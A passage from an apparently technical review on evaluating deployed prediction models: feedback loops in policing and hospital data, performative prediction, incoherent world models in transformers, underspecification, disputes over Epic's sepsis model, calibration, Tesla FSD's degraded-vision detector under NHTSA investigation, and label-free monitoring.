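The proposed correction discards a share of each area's crime records equal to that area's share of police visits. Suppose an officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and has a 10% chance of recording a crime on any day in either area. He records about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping one-tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's leaves about nine from each. In the urn model, red balls represent A and black balls represent B. After each discovery, someone draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. If a fraction x of the balls are red, the chance of adding a red ball is x·λ_A·(1 − x) and the chance of adding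 a black one is (1 − x)·λ_B·x, where λ_A and λ_B are the areas' crime rates. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B.

The correction worked in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing system, though the predictions remained noisy. It discards 82 of the 100 records in the example. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to how often its area is visited would avoid this. Both methods require someone to visit both areas at least occasionally, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports do not reflect the true rates. The same arithmetic would apply to a factory that sends inspectors wherever they have logged the most faults, without dividing by the number of inspections.

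### Performative prediction

In the urn model, patrols change what police record but not how much crime occurs. Predictions can also change the outcomes themselves. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

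PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data this one produced. Retraining finds the best model for the data the previous model produced, so it leaves a stable model unchanged.

"Performative Prediction" gives an example with a feature X that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. Each round of retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and the initial data come from before any model was in use, θ starts at 0.2, rises to 0.24 and then 0.248, and approaches the stable value μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25. The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

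At the stable value, the predictions match the outcomes exactly. At the optimal value, the predictions are slightly too extreme, but they push the outcomes closer to certainty, which lowers the average squared error. Neither definition depends on whether the outcomes are good for anyone, so a bank could reduce its prediction error by making risky borrowers almost certain to default.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error function is well-behaved enough and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions the stable and optimal models lie near each other, but the distance can still matter. In the example, where μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.4, the stable value is 0.08 and the optimal one is 0.25. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic therefore developed methods that minimise performative risk directly. Much other work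 aims at stability. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys several versions of retraining, including one that limits the jump between successive models and one that allows for uncertainty about the data. These can help retraining settle, but the model it settles on may still be harmful.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Suppose a model predicts that a group of patients has a 20% chance of survival, and the hospital withholds a demanding treatment from anyone below 30%. Without the treatment, 20% of the group survive, but 60% would have survived with it. The model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, even though withholding the treatment causes 40 additional deaths per 100 patients.

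Retraining on these records produces 20% again, so the model is performatively stable. A model that predicted 60% would be just as stable, because doctors would treat the patients and 60% would survive. Both models are perfectly calibrated on the data they produce. How doctors treated these patients when the records began determines which model the hospital gets. As in a self-confirming equilibrium, doctors using the 20% model never see the data that would expose its mistake, because they don't treat these patients.

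van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved treatment decisions. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. This means that a model calibrated on past records would have predicted 20% only if doctors were already leaving the group untreated, in which case deployment turned an existing mistake into a rule. If doctors had been treating the group, its past survival would have been 60%, and a check against those records would have shown the prediction to be wrong. Comparing calibration before and after deployment can therefore reveal a change in outcomes, but not a harm that the model inherited.

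Hospitals more often check how well a model separates patients with different outcomes, usually by the AUC. This too can improve as patients are harmed. In a hypothetical case from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital stops giving palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and reserves it for those a model expects to live longest. The model selects patients with slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months under either policy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 under the new policy because the two groups' survival rates differ more.

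Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now:

| New policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treated everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | Treated no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treated everyone | Benefit | Harm |
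| Treat patients at high predicted risk | Treated no one | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes a deliberately simple setting in which the earlier policy was the same for everyone, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays constant. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, so although the table is evidence against relying on the AUC, it is a poor substitute for measuring survival.

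Retraining can make such a model worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 10%. The excluded patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save similar patients, the hospital's own data will not show it.

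### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A useful prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients an 80% risk, and doctors respond with fluids and medication that prevent three-quarters of the expected cases, so only 20 patients develop low blood pressure. The model then appears to exaggerate the risk fourfold, and a standard evaluation would count 80 of its 100 alerts as false alarms. The record would be the same if a poor model had issued those alerts for patients whose risk was only 20% and the treatment had done nothing.

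The hospital might respond by switching off the useful model or retraining it. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn that a model retrained on successfully treated patients may learn to associate dangerous signs with low risk. If doctors respond only to predictions above 50%, the retrained model will give similar patients a 20% risk and raise no alert. Eighty in 100 will then become ill, and the next retraining will restore the 80% prediction. The prediction will keep alternating between the two values indefinitely, even though the model's training never rewarded it for influencing its own data.

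### Measuring what would have happened otherwise

In all these cases, the missing information is the outcome that would have followed a different decision. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for an evaluation come from the decision system that people want to improve.

Fosset and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately monitor the model's technical performance, monitor patients' health, and run studies to test whether the model caused changes in health. Technical performance can stay constant while the benefit disappears, for instance because clinicians no longer act on the alerts. Monitoring health would reveal the loss, but often late, and it can't identify the cause without a comparison group. Their review proposes rules for when a monitoring warning should lead to a formal study. Balcarcel and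 colleagues add that hospitals should record how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them, a fall in accuracy may mean that the treatment is working.

**Randomised exceptions** supply the missing outcomes directly. In the chest-pain example, the hospital could test a random 5% of the 9,000 low-risk patients. It would expect to find 9 cases among the 450 tested, which implies 180 in the whole group. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 80 to 340. If only 0.2% of the group had the disease, the hospital would have a 41% chance of finding no cases. Random testing may be reasonable when it requires only a blood sample, but catheterisation would put 441 people without the disease through an invasive procedure to find the 9 cases.

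Making exceptions to a treatment rule can expose a self-fulfilling prediction with fewer patients when the prediction does more harm. A trial needs about 23 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 60% survival at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% takes about 1,100 in each group. Someone must still doubt the prediction enough to run the trial.

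Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, calculated how a decision-maker should weigh the immediate risk of such exceptions against their future benefit. In the simplest case, which ignores individuals' features, the best policy accepts cases readily at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. This limits risk, but if conditions change later, a system that has almost stopped making exceptions is unlikely to detect the change.

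**Causal estimates** use existing records and expose nobody to additional risk. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome separately for each possible treatment. For example, a model might predict 20% survival without treatment and 60% with it, so treatment is clearly the better choice. But if doctors have never treated that kind of patient, the records contain no data for estimating the 60%. If they treated some, they may have chosen the healthiest for reasons they did not record. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

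Differences between decision-makers can partly substitute for randomisation. Lakkaraju and colleagues use them in a method called *contraction*. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 70. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are on record, and removes the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 70 abscond than of the stricter judge's 70, the model's selection was better. The comparison gives no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) applied a related idea to bail judges in New York City and found that correcting for the missing outcomes made predictions more accurate. Such methods need many decision-makers with different habits, and a hospital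 loses that variation if it makes everyone follow the same model.

**Withheld alerts** can show whether a warning is useful or false. The model runs in every ward, but in randomly chosen wards it records its predictions without showing them to staff. In the sepsis example, about 80 of every 100 flagged patients would develop low blood pressure in the wards without alerts, compared with 20 in the others, so the trial would show both that the predictions were accurate and that acting on them helped. However, about 60 of every 100 patients flagged in the wards without alerts would have an episode that an alert would have prevented.

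Randomising whole wards or hospitals, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest, keeps staff from applying what they learn from one patient's alert to another patient whose alert is withheld. It also requires more patients, because outcomes within a ward tend to be similar. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, a trial needs about three times as many patients as one that randomises individuals. Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Fosset and colleagues therefore prefer trials that adapt as the model and clinical practice change. But withholding an alert is easiest to justify while doctors are unsure whether it helps. Once a trial has settled that question, the case for withholding alerts from some wards becomes much weaker, even though later changes in patients and treatments can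 make the trial's result obsolete.

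## Why tests and stated confidence miss a wrong model

Developers usually test a system before anyone relies on it, using cases whose correct answers they already know. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, which complicates evaluation in a working hospital. But a system with a wrong world model can still score well if the test cases do not depend on the part that is wrong.

### Valid directions from an incoherent map

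In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a world they could describe completely, the Manhattan street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes from records of real taxi rides and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next item in the list, without ever giving them a map.

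One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the city. Both did well on the usual tests. They produced valid routes for about 99% of new pairs of origins and destinations, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every turn they ranked first was legal. A simple classifier could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the first network's internal activity in 91% of cases and from the second's in 99%.

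A test of whether a model makes legal moves is easy to pass, because many different positions allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions may differ only in which moves become illegal hundreds of turns later.

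They therefore compared longer continuations, in two ways:

- **Compression.** Two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so every continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other. The score is the share of such pairs that the network treats alike.
- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different situations, so some continuations are valid after only one of them. Recall is the share of these differences that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the differences it produces that are real.

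They also forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one at a fixed rate. The destination always remained reachable.

| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| With detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| With detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
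| With detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-route training data averaged about 40 items. At a detour rate of 1%, only about a third of routes that long would include a detour, yet 31% of routes failed, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail. The random-walk network was far more robust, but it was also much larger and was trained on 91 million routes instead of 2.9 million. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the variety of the routes.

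Even the random-walk network appeared to have a poor map. Vafa and colleagues drew the streets implied by 6,400 of its routes, using real streets wherever the directions allowed. The drawing had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so a few scattered errors could not explain the network's poor map.

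GPT-4 showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. It solved every puzzle that had one complete answer, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, its judgements about which further clues were possible matched only 21% of the time. Two networks trained on the board game Othello did about equally well on the usual tests, but forcing moves on them immediately broke the one trained on championship games and barely affected the one trained on synthetic games.

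### A sound map, badly used

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activity and reached a different diagnosis. For 99.6% of intersections, they found a pattern of activity that identified when the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. The network also used these patterns. The researchers edited its activity to represent the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next move reached the destination from there in at least one trial. When they inserted the pattern for one intersection and then supplied a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection strengthened the most in 77% of cases.

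According to the preprint, the network had a largely correct map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in few dimensions, so their patterns overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. In one common type of failure, removing this interference eliminated 80% of the probability the network had assigned to illegal turns.

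The signal weakened most when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary data, but 5.4% of the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map. A network that failed in all of them would score only a tenth of a percentage point lower on an ordinary test.

Beckmann and colleagues also question the compression score. They checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the network had located the taxi correctly in all of them, including 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer, reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the network still located the taxi correctly in almost every case. A low score can therefore result from long, unfamiliar rides as well as from an inaccurate map.

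Beckmann and colleagues based this diagnosis on the random-walk network. The shortest-route network broke down much more easily, and its map may be incoherent. The two diagnoses suggest different repairs, since a network that loses its place needs practice on long, indirect rides more than it needs further information about streets. Another option is to change the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that doing so produced substantially better world models from the same random walks. The diagnosis matters less to a passenger, because a correct map does not help if the system is wrong about where it is.

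### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A wrong model can also predict almost perfectly and fail only when someone uses it for a new purpose. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On solar systems outside its training data, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

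The simulations followed Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had learned to represent masses and distances, a little extra training should have been enough for it to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1% of the true forces for orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

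The researchers then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described its output. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a planet's mass but not on its distance from the sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time, so the task was feasible.

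The same work suggests that networks may instead learn which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations in the taxi network. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is usually still legal, which limits the harm but also prevents a test of legal turns from detecting the mistake.

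Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure on orbits to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear prediction of position from the learned symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without accurate positions, the network could not reliably calculate distance or force.

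Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. They report that the network's model then depended on how much history it received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions, as Johannes Kepler had done. With only the most recent positions, it developed a representation of force. Both approaches can predict an undisturbed orbit. But if another star passed nearby, the planet would leave its ellipse, and only the force-based approach could be extended to predict its new path.

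### Equal scores, different models

If two models agree on all ordinary cases, testing them on more ordinary cases cannot show which one is right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training.

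Suppose a factory has two pressure sensors, A and B, that always agreed while engineers were collecting data. Any model of the form

estimate = w × A + (1 − w) × B

will then have the same score, whatever the value of w. Later, B sticks at 4 bar while the true pressure is 10. A model with w = 1 gives the correct pressure, one with w = 0.5 gives 7 bar, and one with w = 0 gives 4. The data offered no reason to prefer one value of w, so an arbitrary detail such as the random numbers used to start training may have determined it.

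D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect by training models that differed only in such details. The models scored nearly the same on held-out data, but their results differed on *stress tests*, which check a specific kind of behaviour that the ordinary score does not cover. The researchers found these differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

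This variation distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a fault improves the model's score. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and one image classifier learned to use the ink as evidence of cancer. Because the ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, training for the best score favours models that use it. In an underspecified problem, a model without the fault can score just as well, but the training procedure does not favour it. Developers may therefore be able to require the right behaviour without losing accuracy.

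Stress tests can compare a model's performance across groups, such as patients of different ages, or under different conditions, such as with images from another scanner. They can also alter one detail of a single case to check whether the output changes when it should not. Each test can detect only a fault that somebody thought to look for. The results may also apply only to the trained model that was tested. If a hospital retrains its model with the same code and data, the new version can have the same overall score but fail a stress test that the old one passed.

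### Tests that use the wrong truth

Medicine often lacks the undisputed set of correct answers that the taxi and orbit experiments had. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical-records software, released a model that estimated patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues checked it in 2021 against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

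Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis, so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. The team's paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* also reported that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases.

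Much of the dispute concerned what counted as sepsis and when it began. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh objected that this trained the model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when, although clinicians are known to miss cases.

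The model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score can rise before the patient meets the formal criteria. A test that counts this rise as an early warning gives the model credit for the doctor's suspicion. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use. Because the team changed both the timing and the definition, the drop from Epic's figures does not measure the effect of either change alone.

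Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. Repeating Epic's test on billing records from more hospitals would therefore not have resolved the dispute.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 still used the old one.

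The new figures also depend on which cases the evaluation includes. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the alert threshold is set to catch 60% of the remaining cases, the model would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases.

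The improved definition of sepsis still depends on clinicians' decisions, because it requires an order for a laboratory culture and treatment with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having had it, so if the model also missed that patient, the test counts its prediction as correct. Alerts could also have prompted the orders that define a case, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

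Evaluators also choose whether to score patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for the same 31,951 hospitalisations, using the second version without local adjustment. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per hospitalisation and 0.62 when they evaluated predictions throughout each stay. The number of false alerts for each true one rose from about 6 to 24.

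Scoring whole hospitalisations made the model look better partly because most patients without sepsis went home within hours, leaving little time for a false alarm. This scoring also ignored false alarms that came more than eight hours before sepsis began. In their preprint, Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a common way to reduce unnecessary alerts, silencing the software for eight hours after each one. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful warnings.

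### What a confidence figure covers

Many systems attach a probability to each output, and operators may hope that it will be low when the model is wrong. Such a probability is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that for every value p the system states:

P(event | stated probability = p) = p

To check this, analysts group predictions with similar probabilities and compare each group's average prediction with how often the event happened. A common summary, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap across the groups, weighted by their size:

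ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total, f_b is the observed frequency and c_b is the average stated probability. An error of 0 means f_b equals c_b in every group.

However, agreement within a group can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a vehicle's camera system identifies objects in 1,000 images and reports 90% confidence each time.

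| Conditions | Images | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 900 | 864 | 96% |
| Fog | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The calibration error is 0, so the system passes. If the vehicle then spends a night in fog, the system still reports 90% confidence but is right only 36% of the time. Engineers could correct the probabilities using labelled images from fog, but they would first have to realise that fog makes the system less accurate.

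A change in how common a condition is can have a similar effect. Across the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. Suppose a calibrated model gives a patient a 20% risk in the health system with the highest rate. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the same symptoms in the health system with the lowest rate has a risk of only about 7%, even if the disease looks identical in both places. A model that still reports 20% overstates the risk almost threefold.

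The same score from Epic's sepsis model can mean very different things in different health systems. To catch 60% of the sepsis cases, one health system would have to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, although all four health systems in the study had adjusted the model to their own patients. The scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but Tuttle and colleagues point out that they are not absolute probabilities. Several outside evaluations had found the first version of the model poorly calibrated.

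Language models can supply two kinds of confidence figure. One is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, but this also depends on how many other ways the answer could have been phrased. The other is a percentage the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. The same model produces both the answer and the percentage, so the percentage can repeat the answer's error. Either figure may be useful once someone has checked it against real outcomes, but the check applies only to the kinds of question it included.

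*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) argues that "model likelihood is not a safety certificate" for systems that control machines. The review, by the founder of the company STATE16, presents no measurements of its own but gives the example of a warehouse robot that travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. The robot covers 0.30 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.45 metres while braking. With a safety margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If an obstruction leaves only 0.80 metres that it can rely on, it should not proceed, however high its planning software's confidence is.

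This check uses physical limits instead of the model's confidence, but it still needs a correct measurement of the clear distance. If an outdated map shows 2 metres of open floor where there is now an obstacle, the robot will pass the check and hit the obstacle. The robot therefore also needs a way to detect when its information about its surroundings has become unreliable.

### Tesla's detector of degraded vision

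Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), depends on a detector of this kind. FSD can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar from the system and rely on cameras alone. It also added software intended to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating this software in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it published its summary closing the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One person died and another was injured. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

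In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of them, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If a camera system misses a car in the glare, its display may look the same as it would on an empty road.

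A last-moment alert ends the detection delay, but by then the driver can do almost nothing. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres each second. Even if the driver reacts instantly and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres to stop.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Its own analysis concluded that if the cars had had the update, it might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information about when Tesla had installed this technique or in which cars.

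Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes during parts of the period. Crash reports also omit occasions when the detector failed but nothing was in the way. Calculating how often the detector works would require a record of every time the cameras' view was poor, which crash reports do not provide.

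NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, in March 2026. This does not mean it has found a defect. In July it sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), to answer by August 12. The letter describes the investigation as ongoing and says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD's vision was impaired or that they needed to intervene.

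NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Finally, it asks for an explanation of an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

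In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes caused the detector to miss more genuine cases. A stricter threshold for raising an alert usually has that effect. NHTSA requested counts of correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the detector, and of training and test examples that contained fog, glare or dust. If the test contained few such examples, high overall accuracy would be little evidence that the detector works in those conditions.

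## Monitoring when the right answers are not known

Tesla's detector has to raise its alert before anyone knows what the cameras have missed. Most monitoring of deployed systems has the same difficulty. A test set includes the right answers, but in a hospital or factory they may arrive weeks later, for only some cases, or never.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A monitor can track a model's inputs, its outputs, or the outcomes that later show whether those outputs were right. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so much of the software for monitoring AI looks for *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. But checking inputs for shift can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones that don't alter the inputs.

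Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. With invented error rates, their scenarios might look like this:

| Situation | Patients under 60 | Error rate under 60 | Error rate at 60 and over | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| More young patients | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
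| More old patients | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| New infection, severe in the young | 50% | 14% | 10% | 12% |

A monitor that compares patients' ages with those in the development data would raise an alarm in the second and third rows, although the model makes fewer errors in the second. It would raise no alarm in the fourth, where the error rate has doubled. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs *covariate shift*, and a change in how inputs relate to outcomes *concept shift*.

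Monitoring outputs does not help with the fourth row. A fixed model calculates its output from its input, so if the mix of patients stays the same, the mix of risk scores does too. Output monitoring can still catch a broken data feed or the wrong software version. But a rise in alerts can mean sicker patients or worse predictions, and the number of alerts alone can't show which. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) lists a study in which sepsis alerts rose by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic and the hospital temporarily switched the model off.

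### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal accuracy

Suppose a model diagnoses a disease whenever a scan shows a certain shadow. During development, 200 of every 1,000 patients had the shadow, and 160 of those had the disease. Of the 800 without it, 40 had the disease. The model therefore made 80 errors per 1,000 patients, half of them false alarms and half missed cases. Some time after deployment, 500 of every 1,000 scans show the shadow, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill. At least three explanations fit:

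| Explanation | Patients with the disease | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| More patients have the shadow, and it means what it meant before | 425 | 125 |
| The disease is more common, and it causes the shadow as often as before | 600 | 140 |
| A faulty scanner adds the shadow to 300 healthy patients' scans | 200 | 380 |

The model receives the same data in all three cases, so nobody can determine from that data whether its error rate is 12.5% or 38%.

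Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this limit is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the original data and the new inputs, one can calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on those inputs only with a further assumption that determines how they relate to their outcomes.

A method that could find any model's accuracy from unlabelled data could also be used to find the answers. An analyst could take two models that differ only in their diagnosis for one kind of patient and compare their accuracies. The more accurate model would be the one whose diagnosis is usually right for those patients. By repeating this for every kind of patient, the analyst could build the best possible model without any recorded diagnoses. Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data is therefore as hard as building the best possible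 model from it.

Methods for estimating accuracy without labels must assume something about how the data have shifted. Under *covariate shift*, the analyst assumes that each kind of input still leads to the same outcomes, and weights the known error rates by how common each kind of input has become. This gives the 125 errors in the first row of the table. The method works only for kinds of input that appeared in the original data. Under *label shift*, the analyst assumes that each disease still produces the same inputs and that only its frequency has changed, and the estimate is 140 errors. The two estimates are similar in this example, and the main danger is a scanner fault that fits neither assumption.

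Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method that uses the model's own confidence. If the model is wrong on 10% of held-out cases, they find the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below. If 25% of new cases fall below the same level, they estimate an error rate of 25%. On image and text benchmarks, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that confidence falls as errors rise. A camera system that is just as confident in fog as in clear weather would get the same estimated error rate in both, however many objects it missed.

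### Disagreement between equally good models

Another approach is to compare the deployed model with alternatives that fit the original data equally well. In the earlier example of a factory that weights readings from two pressure sensors, A and B, such models gave answers from 4 to 10 bar after B stuck. An engineer who compared them would know that something was wrong without knowing the true pressure.

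Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, base a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in three stages:

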